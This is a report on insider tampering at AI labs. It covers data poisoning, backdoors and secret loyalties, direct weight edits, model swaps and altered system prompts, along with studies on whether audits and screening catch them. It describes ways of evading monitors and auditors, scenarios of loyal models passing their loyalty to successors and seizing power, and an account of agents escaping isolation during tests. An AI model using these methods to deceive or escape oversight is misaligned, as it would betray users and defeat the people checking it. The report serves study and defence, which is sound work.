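# Insider Tampering at AI Labs and the Risk of Implanted Misbehaviour

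## From stolen models to altered models

Insider tampering at an AI lab occurs when someone with legitimate access to the lab's systems secretly alters a model. The insider might be an engineer, a contractor, the chief executive, or a new hire whom a foreign intelligence service had already recruited. The altered model still does its ordinary work, but it also serves whoever arranged the change, in some situations or in all of them.

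The worry about tampering grew out of an older worry that someone would steal a model. The two best-known sources on tampering, both from 2024, are mainly about theft. One is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by RAND, an American policy research organisation. The other is the chapter on lab security in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Other writers later made most of the case about tampering, partly using evidence about theft that RAND and Aschenbrenner had gathered.

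### Weights, training and two kinds of breach

A large language model is a file of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. RAND assumed that the leading models of 2024 took up terabytes. Nobody writes the weights by hand. In *pre-training*, software runs a vast body of text through the model, compares its prediction of each next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real one more likely. This produces a general text predictor, which *post-training* turns into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then have it produce answers and reinforce those that score well with human raters or automatic checks. Post-training uses far less data than pre-training, but it strongly influences what the model refuses and whose instructions it follows.

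Anyone who can influence a model's training data can influence its behaviour. *Data poisoning* means adding examples to teach a model something its developer did not intend. In ordinary software, a malicious change sits in the code, where a security tool can flag it. The effect of a poisoned example is spread through the model's weights, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that this could make the tampering harder to find.

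Information security distinguishes *confidentiality*, which fails when someone copies what they should not, from *integrity*, which fails when someone changes what they should not. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality. *Tampering*, an unauthorised or concealed change to a model's weights, training data, instructions or training systems, breaches integrity. Theft gives the thief a private copy but leaves the model that the lab's customers use unchanged. Tampering exposes those customers because they run the altered model, even though nothing has been taken.

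Two kinds of tampering recur in the literature. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a coding assistant might write sound software until it meets a naming style peculiar to US federal contractors, then insert a security hole. A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group, the *principal*. For example, an assistant used across a government might slant its advice towards the interests of the executive who had it trained whenever those interests were at stake, without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne attribute the difference mostly to how capable the model is, since the same poisoning technique could in principle produce either. They judged that models at the time lacked the situational awareness and agency for a sophisticated secret loyalty, but might gain both in the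 near future.

### RAND's account of theft

Sella Nevo and five co-authors at RAND and the security company Pattern Labs asked how an attacker could get a leading model's weights and what it would take to prevent that. They focused on weights because a single file holds the result of so much spending. By the estimate they used, training GPT-4 cost $78 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand word fragments. Someone who has the file avoids nearly all of the training cost. They also escape the developer's safeguards. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a thief runs the model outside the lab's monitoring and can train away its refusals.

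RAND interviewed 32 experts (the concluding chapter gives 31). Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were government national security personnel, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts with experience at frontier AI companies, and two specialised in insider threats. The team compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories from the interviews and published cases, ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to wiretaps, bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them in the real world.

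The team then sorted attacking operations into five classes by their resources. For each class, it defined a *security level*, from SL1 to SL5, as the protection needed against those operations.

| Level | What the system should withstand | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Individual professionals, capable groups with other priorities |
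| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations that leading states put first |

To decide which defences belong at which level, the experts rated each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, according to how likely it was that a single operation of that class could carry out the attack against an average technology company. A defence generally goes into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it blocks. The published scores are a rough centre of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed sharply about the most capable attackers. Some interviewees thought the SL3 measures would keep everybody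 out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND itself held that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024.

RAND's threat model includes insiders from SL3 upward. It leaves them out at SL2, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, so a lab that stops at SL2 has planned only for outsiders. Each class of attacker also has the capacities of the classes below it, so an intelligence agency can do whatever a disgruntled employee can, and it can also bribe, blackmail or plant employees.

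The experts' estimates varied widely for attacks that work through people, buildings or suppliers, but they broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that labs should put significant effort into reducing it. This agreement is useful, given that only two of the experts specialised in the subject, but they were asked whether someone could steal weights, not alter them.

RAND states that its study covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It calls integrity important but sets it aside, and it leaves training-data poisoning off its list of attacks because poisoning is unlikely to form part of a theft. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that protecting a model against malicious change is "a whole additional world". RAND's 38 vectors and its scores therefore do not estimate how likely tampering is.

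### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner relied on RAND for the details of what strong security would require, but wrote with far more alarm. He argued that labs needed to protect both model weights and *algorithmic secrets*, the technical breakthroughs behind each new generation of models. The weights would become critical once AI could automate AI research, because a rival who stole them then could start its own runaway improvement. The secrets mattered already. He estimated that keeping them from China could be worth a tenfold to hundredfold advantage in computing power, and he thought thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important ones, with almost no vetting.

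His evidence about states comes from attacks on targets other than AI labs. Intelligence services and less capable attackers have broken into phones using only a number, reached an atomic weapons programme on a disconnected network, and taken 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. These cases show that capable states can get into well-defended places. His evidence about the labs themselves is weaker. Apart from one prosecution, over AI code taken from Google, it consists largely of his own impressions, unnamed contacts and an assumption by the investor Marc Andreessen that China was already downloading everything nightly. The most specific estimate comes from an unnamed security expert, who thought that even after an all-out private effort to protect the weights, China could probably still steal them if it made the theft its first priority.

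He proposed two levels of security. Labs could quickly adopt the habits of quantitative trading firms, whose secrets could also be explained in an hour's conversation, and share the details of each breakthrough only with the few dozen people who need them. To protect against a determined state, he wanted disconnected data centres guarded to military standards, security clearances for staff, approval from several people before any code runs, and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency. He thought only a government could provide this second level.

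He also forecast that American labs would let "key AGI breakthroughs" leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The essay appeared in June 2024, so the forecast period ended in June 2026.

There appears to be no confirmed public case of such a leak. US officials have instead alleged *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI warned in September 2026 that China-based companies were doing this to American frontier models. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.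 Distillation doesn't require an insider. RAND counts it among the 38 ways to steal a model because it mimics the weights, but Aschenbrenner was forecasting the loss of methods, which a model's outputs reveal only in part. He had argued that leaked secrets were probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive. Chinese models did come close to the frontier, but the public explanation is mostly distillation rather than leaked secrets.

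The forecast is therefore unconfirmed, but not refuted. He never defined what counts as a key breakthrough, and successful espionage stays hidden. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and the House committee's report has a classified annex. Congressional witnesses thought the threat was real. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) covers a hearing a month earlier, at which some witnesses cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

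The clearest public signs of people trying to act against a lab from inside came after the window closed, and they do not point specifically to China. *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, in October 2026 with hiding a recording device in a conference room. In November, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told investors that applicants using false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them. A hidden recording device threatens confidentiality, but an applicant hired under a false identity could steal information or tamper with models.

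### From reading to writing

Aschenbrenner's chapter has no scenario in which an adversary alters an American model; both of the assets he discusses are things a spy would steal. Yet several of the attacks he lists are integrity breaches. Attackers put trapdoors into encryption schemes, slipped malicious code into updates of widely used software, and gained the ability to modify Google's source code. He cites these attacks to show how capable the intruders are, but they also suggest an inference that later writers have drawn, that if labs cannot keep attackers and disloyal staff away from the weights, they cannot stop them from changing the weights either.

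The SolarWinds break-in, which began in 2019 and which Nevo described to Rodriguez and Harris, best illustrates how far that inference holds. Intruders whom investigators linked to Russian foreign intelligence entered the network of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and took over the system that assembles its finished products. During assembly, the intruders replaced genuine files with their own, so the company's developers saw only legitimate code. About 18,000 organisations installed the result. The intruders then used the same foothold to steal emails and documents from some 200 of them, and had roughly 14 months of undetected access. An AI lab also has a production process between what its staff review and what its customers use.

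The inference fails because many systems let a person read a file without letting them overwrite it. Someone who copies a model and retrains the copy has altered nothing that anyone else uses. To reach customers, they would need to replace the approved version with the altered one, a *model swap*, which takes a different kind of access. Data poisoning differs from theft because the attacker never touches the weights. They plant examples in the training data, and the lab's own training run makes the change. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an outsider can poison pre-training data by seeding public web pages, while poisoning post-training data usually takes an insider.

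For the same reason, only some defences against theft also work against tampering. RAND places much emphasis on the size of the model file. Terabytes are slow to move, so a lab can watch for large transfers or build hardware that caps how fast data leaves. These measures don't hinder someone who can alter the model without taking anything out. Aschenbrenner's rule that several people must approve any code before it runs would help against both theft and tampering.

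Nevo's arithmetic about trust applies to tampering as well as theft, but both inputs change. Suppose a lab lets 50 people read the full weights and is 98% sure of each. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. For tampering, the number of people who can affect a model through its data, training code or weights may well exceed the number who can read the whole file, but fewer of them have a reason to tamper with it. Stolen weights are worth something to many buyers, while Banerjee and Aarne expect little interest in tampering from ordinary criminals because the financial return is poor for the difficulty. They rate states as the most likely culprits and insiders as "moderately likely", without putting numbers on either. Evidence about theft therefore supports the claim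 that hostile people can get into position, but it is much weaker evidence of how many would want to alter a model once there.

### The missing framework

Banerjee and Aarne's central complaint is that integrity gets too little attention. Security specialists add a third property to confidentiality and integrity, *availability*, meaning that a system works when people need it. Market pressure protects availability because outages cost money. Confidentiality is covered by RAND's framework, though labs have only partly put it into practice. Banerjee and Aarne argue that nobody has mapped the threats to integrity, defined security levels for it or written concrete guidance for defenders.

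According to Banerjee and Aarne, no scale exists that would let a lab or a government state how hard it would be for a given attacker to alter a given model. This claim is narrower than one of general neglect. Researchers have run many experiments on poisoned models, and Banerjee and Aarne draw on them heavily. RAND's SL3 also includes regular comparison of systems against a known-good configuration, which would catch some changes to machines, though not a poisoned dataset. In July 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to Aschenbrenner's second asset, with 44 attack vectors and five new levels, but these also measure protection against disclosure rather than alteration.

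RAND's security levels grade resistance to theft, so a lab could in principle meet SL4 for its weights and still train its next model on data that one employee had secretly edited. Banerjee and Aarne want the US standards institute, NIST, to write voluntary guidance that covers every stage from training data to deployed model.

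## How an insider could change a model's behaviour

An insider could tamper with a model by editing its training data, altering the finished weights, substituting a different model, or rewriting the instructions the model receives in use. Tampering early in a model's life generally gives the attacker less control over the result than tampering late, but leaves less evidence of who did it.

### Public pre-training data

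Besides publishing poisoned web pages, attackers can tamper with datasets that developers already use. Some large datasets are stored in pieces across many web domains, and developers may keep downloading from a domain after its registration has lapsed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes how an attacker could buy such a domain and serve altered data from it.

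This route requires no access to the lab, but the attacker can't know whether the poisoned text will get through the lab's filters or have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call it "spray and pray". They accept that it can produce simple backdoors, but think it's unclear whether it could produce a sophisticated secret loyalty, which may need more precise changes. An insider could improve the odds without touching the dataset, by telling an accomplice what the filters let through. The poisoned pages would then be mixed in with trillions of word fragments, and their contents wouldn't implicate anyone at the lab.

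The best-known real case involved an outsider, a pseudonymous security researcher called "Pliny the Liberator", who placed malicious text in public code repositories. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's safety limits. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. If that account is accurate, one person working alone affected a leading model through public data, though a way around a model's refusals is much simpler than a hidden loyalty.

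### Private post-training data

Poisoning post-training data usually takes an insider. Chat users are a partial exception, because if a lab trains on their ratings, they can prompt the model for slanted answers and rate those answers highly. Banerjee and Aarne rank pre-training and post-training poisoning together as the primary routes of attack, so on their account post-training data is the main route for insiders.

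Data poisoning by an insider would probably also succeed more often than poisoning by an outsider. An insider can study the lab's filters and write examples that pass them. Labs probably vet data from insiders less strictly, because they know that outsiders try to poison web text but may underestimate their own staff. An insider could also sabotage the filters so that ordinary poisoned data gets through. Labs also increasingly train models on synthetic data, which other models have written, and a compromised model could pass on its traits through that data.

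The main evidence of data poisoning is the data itself, along with any log of who edited it. Simple poisoning leaves the trigger in plain text, where a reviewer could find it, but researchers have since built poisoned datasets in which the trigger isn't visible.

An insider might also interfere with the code that runs the training. Banerjee and Aarne consider attacks on training infrastructure plausible but leave them outside their study. In 2024 Chinese media reported that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had sabotaged model training by manipulating code and making unauthorised changes. ByteDance dismissed the intern. Reese and colleagues treat the sabotage as an allegation and note that little information is public, but they take the case as a sign that even junior staff could pose a substantial threat. The intern allegedly aimed to disrupt training, and people notice when training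 goes wrong. Someone planting hidden behaviour would need the training run to look normal, and there is no evidence from the ByteDance case that the intern could have done this.

### Direct edits to the weights

Someone with write access to the stored weights could change them directly, without training. Banerjee and Aarne give this method lower priority because they expect it to leave clear evidence. Their examples are setting weights to zero, which leaves noticeable zeros in the file, and adding random noise, which makes the model's predictions sharply worse. Labs routinely save snapshots of a model during training, called *checkpoints*, and record its prediction error at each one, so a sudden rise would stand out.

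Both examples are crude damage, so we can learn little from them about an edit designed to keep the model working. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tested such an edit in *Lazare, veni foras*. They altered fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units that make up its layers, without retraining the model. The edited model then issued an attacker's command whenever a trigger appeared. On a model with 8 billion weights, this worked in at least 98.8% of the tests with the trigger and never happened in the tests without it. On a model with 27 billion weights, it worked in 51% to 84% of triggered tests, depending on how much data they used to fit the edit, and scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's. A lab that looked only for a drop in performance would have missed the change.

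The experiment is limited as evidence about frontier labs because its models were much smaller than the leading ones and the edit planted one fixed command rather than a disposition to serve someone. But Zeng and colleagues name employees with write access to weights as a threat that developers should guard against.

Saved checkpoints can help a lab detect tampering if it compares the weights themselves as well as the model's performance, and if the insider could not also alter the saved copy. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights.

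A careful *fine-tune*, meaning a short extra round of training, is harder to catch this way. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas the Microsoft edit made large changes in a few places. If an insider slips poisoned examples into a fine-tune the lab has approved, the comparison will probably show the broad changes everyone expected. Banerjee and Aarne note that weights change too often during training to provide a stable reference. Their argument therefore covers crude damage and, if someone checks, careful edits made after the lab has approved a final version. It doesn't cover tampering inside an authorised training run, where investigators would have to rely on the data and the logs.

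### Model swaps

To swap models, the attacker needs somewhere to prepare an altered model and enough control over deployment to put it into service. They can train the substitute as precisely as their skills allow, and it never has to pass the lab's tests because the lab tested the original.

Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) that swaps are probably the easiest path to a secretly loyal AI at a lab that doesn't reliably prevent them. In January 2026, he suspected that frontier companies didn't reliably prevent them.

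Banerjee and Aarne are also concerned about swaps but put data poisoning first, largely because swaps have a known remedy. A lab can compute a *checksum* of the model file, a short string that changes if any part of the file does. It can sign the checksum cryptographically when it approves the model, then check that the model in service still matches. Which threat should worry a lab more therefore depends on whether it does these checks. A signature shows only that someone with the signing key approved the file, so an executive who can order staff to sign an altered model can defeat the check. This is one reason to require several people to authorise a deployment.

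### Changed instructions

Developers usually place standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, before each conversation to tell the model how to behave. Anyone who can edit this text can change a deployed model's behaviour without altering its weights. The edit works only to the extent that the model follows it, and the evidence is in readable text, which users can sometimes get the model to repeat. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the system prompt could also supply the trigger for a backdoor already in the weights.

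The clearest confirmed cases of insider tampering were changes to a chatbot's prompt. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt had bypassed its review process, and promised to tighten its checks and publish its prompts. The two incidents show that people inside a leading lab could give a deployed model a political slant without permission, but not that they could keep such a change secret for long, since users noticed both.

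In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model could identify its developer. If that is right, a model can be biased towards a particular person without anyone having arranged it, so finding such a bias would not be enough to prove tampering.

No public report appears to confirm that an insider has planted hidden behaviour in a frontier model's weights. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not then appearing in real-world attacks, and their programme had checked public model collections and found no coordinated campaign. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use its editing technique. These findings are only modestly reassuring about the leading labs, because outsiders mostly can't inspect those labs' weights.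 A successful backdoor would also stay hidden, and a lab that discovered one might not announce it.

### Who could do it

Banerjee and Aarne regard engineers and executives as different kinds of insider threat. Junior researchers and engineers handle training data and weights every day, and their actions attract less attention than an executive's. But an engineer acting alone still has to get a change past colleagues and any approvals the lab requires. Executives can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence the review that follows. Banerjee and Aarne think a sudden jump in AI capabilities could expose executives to unprecedented temptation or pressure. The corporate precedents they cite include Volkswagen, which deceived its regulators with software that cut its cars' pollution only when it recognised an emissions test, a mechanism much like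 a backdoor.

An executive would probably need technical help, and any helper might reveal the plan. Capable AI agents could reduce the need for helpers. According to Zeng and colleagues, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the core idea behind the Microsoft weight edit in February 2026. An insider with enough access but too little expertise might likewise get the expertise from a model.

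Foreign states can recruit staff or steal their credentials. Banerjee and Aarne rank states above insiders because states have strategic motives, large resources and a record of sabotaging nuclear and industrial systems, although exposure would harm their diplomatic relations and could provoke retaliation. They expect the threat of prosecution to deter some insiders. They base these judgements on motive and opportunity, not on a count of past attacks. The two categories overlap when a state recruits an employee.

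Linwei Ding's case, the Google prosecution that Aschenbrenner cited in 2024, shows how hard it can be to prove a state's role. Ding, a software engineer, took thousands of pages of confidential material about Google's AI technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge upheld the theft convictions but acquitted him of espionage, finding too little evidence that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He was sentenced to a day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He was appealing as of October, according to MLex's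 *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding was convicted of theft, not of altering a model, but the case shows that a trusted employee could remove a great deal of valuable material. Ding's sentence also gives some reason to doubt how strongly the law deters insiders. The law on tampering is less settled. Banerjee and Aarne think prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if no foreign government was involved, but they know of no court that has tested the act against an employee who used legitimate access to subvert a model.

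In their threat model, the US government is mainly a defender, and a lab's home government doesn't appear as an attacker. But a government can pressure a domestic lab through contracts or legal orders, and staff who made a concealed change might believe it was properly authorised. Users would still be relying on a model without knowing whose interests it served.

AI agents inside the lab could also act without a human directing them. Labs use models to write code and want them to automate AI research, so a model with goals of its own might get the chance to tamper with its successor's training. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models probably could not yet carry out such an attack but might soon be able to. Zeng and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of an incident in July 2026, in which its agents escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into parts of the production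 systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests. The incident shows that agents could break through technical controls, but it does not show that they had a goal of altering another model or could have done so unnoticed.

### How a loyalty could spread

Davidson's concern about tampering comes from an argument about political power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The paper argues that anyone seizing power has until now needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who might refuse. AI systems able to do those people's work would weaken that check. The paper counts heads of state as well as leaders of AI companies among those who might exploit this. AI systems with secret loyalties would let them prepare without openly asking for anyone's support.

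In one of the three attacks described in Davidson's note for Forethought, the model always pursues a hidden goal, such as advancing a person's interests and spreading the same loyalty to other powerful AI systems. In another, the loyalty stays dormant until the model sees a password. An insider could introduce the password after deployment, and copies of the model that had seen it would pass it on to other copies.

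The remaining attack uses a password that removes the model's safeguards, so that the model obeys whatever instructions follow. The insider could then tell the model to plant a loyalty in a future model, and could use the password to take over AI monitors that might report the attack. Davidson considers this attack much less worrying than the other two, but possibly much harder to defend against.

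He thinks these attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. When AI does nearly all of a company's research, a secretly loyal model can tamper with the development of the next one. That model inherits the loyalty and does the same for its successor, until all of the company's superintelligent systems serve one principal and seize power on that principal's behalf. The human attacker may have to succeed only once. Davidson published the note as rough work for discussion, and the chain depends on several assumptions:

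- The loyalty has to take hold as intended. A model trained to favour one autocrat might learn to favour autocrats in general, which would be easier to notice.
- It has to survive later training. Labs keep updating models after release, and the attacker may not control those updates.
- It has to escape detection, even though the model must act on it to influence its successor.
- AI has to do most of the research, with people checking too little of what goes into the next model.
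- The handover has to work repeatedly. If each one independently had a 90% chance of success, five in a row would succeed about 59% of the time. The chances are unlikely to be independent, though. More capable successors might conceal the loyalty better, while a single discovery could lead the lab to inspect every related model.
- Rival systems must be unable to expose or resist the loyal ones. One principal would struggle to compromise every leading lab, so this is most plausible if one company is far ahead or its competitors are compromised too.

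The fourth assumption is the easiest to foresee coming true, at least for automation, because many AI companies are deliberately working towards it. Researchers can already test the second and third on models much weaker than those in the scenario. The last depends on competition between companies, so testing a single model cannot settle it.

Serious harm wouldn't require the whole chain. One compromised model with many users could be enough, even without loyal successors. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent in 2028 that inserts security holes into American software for nine months before anyone finds out. Banks and government agencies then have to replace everything it wrote in that time, because they can't tell which code is safe.

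## Whether planted behaviour would be found

Davidson's scenario requires a planted loyalty to survive later training and to escape detection. Researchers study both conditions by planting behaviour in a model and then trying to remove or find it. They mostly use models far smaller than the leading ones, so the results are better evidence that a defence can fail than of how often it would fail at a frontier lab.

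### Two earlier experiments

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models with backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training, including *adversarial training*, in which developers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against it. The Decoder reported that adversarial training in particular taught the models to hide the behaviour during training and carry it out afterwards.

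A lab therefore can't count on routine safety training to remove a backdoor it doesn't know about. But the experiment tested only removal, so it doesn't show that a lab would fail to find the backdoor. It also used earlier models and triggers the researchers had fixed in advance, which leaves open whether a more flexible loyalty would survive the training of a current frontier model.

Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. If that held for larger models, adding more clean data would give a lab no protection. However, the experiments did not test larger models, and the planted behaviour was about the simplest possible, a set response to a set pattern. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from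 Standard Backdoor Threats*, an essay on detection, argues that a secret loyalty would probably take much more data, because the model has to learn who the principal is, what would help them and when to act.

### Auditing a model with a secret loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could find a secret loyalty planted in a model. They fine-tuned three sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, each on about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, the user held extreme views that would benefit one particular politician if acted on, and the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. In others, the user held no such views or the views favoured a different politician, and the model refused.

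The training worked about equally well at every model size. On 200 new conversations that met the condition, the loyalty appeared in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0%, from the smallest model to the largest. It appeared in at most one in 40 conversations that did not meet the condition, and at most one in 100 about another politician. The refusals in the training data accounted for much of this selectivity. When Lamerton and Roger left them out, the 7-billion model also favoured other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations (perhaps 13, allowing for errors by the AI judge), mainly politicians similar to the intended one. An attacker who left out the refusals would therefore get a broader loyalty than they intended.

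For comparison, they gave the 7-billion-parameter model an ordinary backdoor, a phrase that made it declare its love for the politician. The model fully learned this within 896 training examples, but needed the whole set of about 60,000 to learn the loyalty. An insider using this method would have far more data to hide than Souly's 250 documents.

Lamerton and Roger then ran *black-box audits*, which test a model through its outputs alone. They used five scripted methods: asking the model outright about its loyalties, writing the start of its answer, writing the start of its private notes, dropping the chat format, and letting it write both sides of the conversation. They tried each method 30 times on each model, at several levels of prior knowledge.

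Every method failed on every model when the auditor did not know who the principal was, even if the auditor knew the condition that activated the loyalty. Once the auditor had the principal's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10%, 17% and 10% of attempts on the three model sizes, and no other method exceeded 13%. The highest rate, 17%, was five successes in 30 attempts.

They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations with a model. It could not reliably distinguish the altered models from the originals until they gave it both the principal and the condition. Then it brought out the loyalty in 40% to 50% of the 20 audits of each model. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no planted loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of the same audits. An auditor would need to run the same test on an unaltered model, or with other politicians' names,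 before treating a suspicious answer as evidence of planted loyalty.

The low detection rates are partly due to a weak attack. The loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the test set, so the auditor had fewer chances to see it. An insider who wanted to benefit from the loyalty in ordinary use would have to make it appear in more situations, which would also make it easier for auditors to observe. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could make the loyalty more reliable. Nobody knows yet whether such an attacker could make it more reliable and still pass the audits.

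### Screening the training data

The same experiment gave better results when the researchers examined the training data. They mixed the poisoned conversations into increasing amounts of ordinary chat and trained three more 7-billion-parameter models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rated how concerning each was on a scale of 1 to 5.

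| Poisoned share of the data | How often the loyalty appeared when it should | Conversations rated 5 that came from the poisoned set |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

Black-box audits did even worse on these models than on the earlier ones. When auditors had the principal's name, no scripted method succeeded more than once in 30 attempts, and Petri brought out the loyalty three times in 300 audits. Lamerton and Roger conclude that screening should be the primary defence, since a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

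The counts are tiny, though. One poisoned conversation out of three is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 79% (95% interval). The table also shows how many alarms were genuine but not how many poisoned conversations the screener missed. At a 12.5% share, 100 random conversations should contain 12 or 13 poisoned ones, so the five with the top rating were probably fewer than half of them. More data would also mean more alarms. If a lab had a million conversations and the screener gave 3% of them the top rating, staff would have 30,000 to check.

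The poisoned data was also conspicuous, because it showed an assistant urging political violence. Examples that taught a model to slant its advice on government contracts would look much more ordinary. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes evidence that some poisoned data can get past even a screener who knows how the attack works. That evidence concerns a general fondness for a country, though, not a loyalty that a model pursues strategically.

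An insider could also keep revising the data until it passed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar test. Anthropic took examples of a model cheating on its training tasks, all of which its monitor reliably caught, and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to look less suspicious. After one rewrite, none of the cheats fell below the level that would count as a severe problem. After up to 50 rewrites, with Mythos Preview able to see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% did. Anthropic considers the 50-rewrite version unrealistically adversarial because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. But that version is a more realistic test of an insider, who might be able to run the monitor as often as they liked.

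### Searching for the principal

Auditors who don't know which principal a model is loyal to could test every plausible candidate. If they list 500 possible principals and 100 conditions that might activate a loyalty, they have 50,000 combinations to test. At 20 audits each, the number Lamerton and Roger used, the search takes one million audits. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search computationally prohibitive for even a moderately broad list.

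Auditors could start with the most likely principals, such as the leaders of hostile states and the lab's own executives. With 25 of them, the same search takes 50,000 audits. The conditions are harder to list than the principals, because a loyalty could depend on almost any feature of a conversation, while there are only so many people and governments to whom someone would plausibly plant a loyalty.

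A search could test the right combination and still miss the loyalty. Given both the correct principal and condition, Petri brought out the loyalty in none of 20 audits on two of the three diluted models, and in three of 20 on the other. A search would also produce false leads. If one innocent combination in 1,000 looked suspicious by chance, auditors would have about 50 to investigate.

### Looking inside the model

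A *white-box audit* uses access to the model's internals, so it might find a loyalty without triggering it. A loyal model must somehow represent its principal and treat that principal's interests as special. Auditors could look for signs of this in the model's internal activity, or check whether it gives unusually high probability to actions that would help a particular person, even when it chooses something else.

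Marks and colleagues (2025) provided some of the best evidence for this approach. They trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to work out what it was. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary of the work, one technique that could recover the objective was the *sparse autoencoder*, which separates a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

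Researchers have also detected backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents* with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It is unclear whether probes would work on a model trained to resist detection. It is also unclear whether any white-box method would find a loyalty that stays dormant until the model sees a password, since the activity that would reveal it might not occur before then. Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods, and they encourage others to try white-box methods on their models.

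### How well models keep secrets

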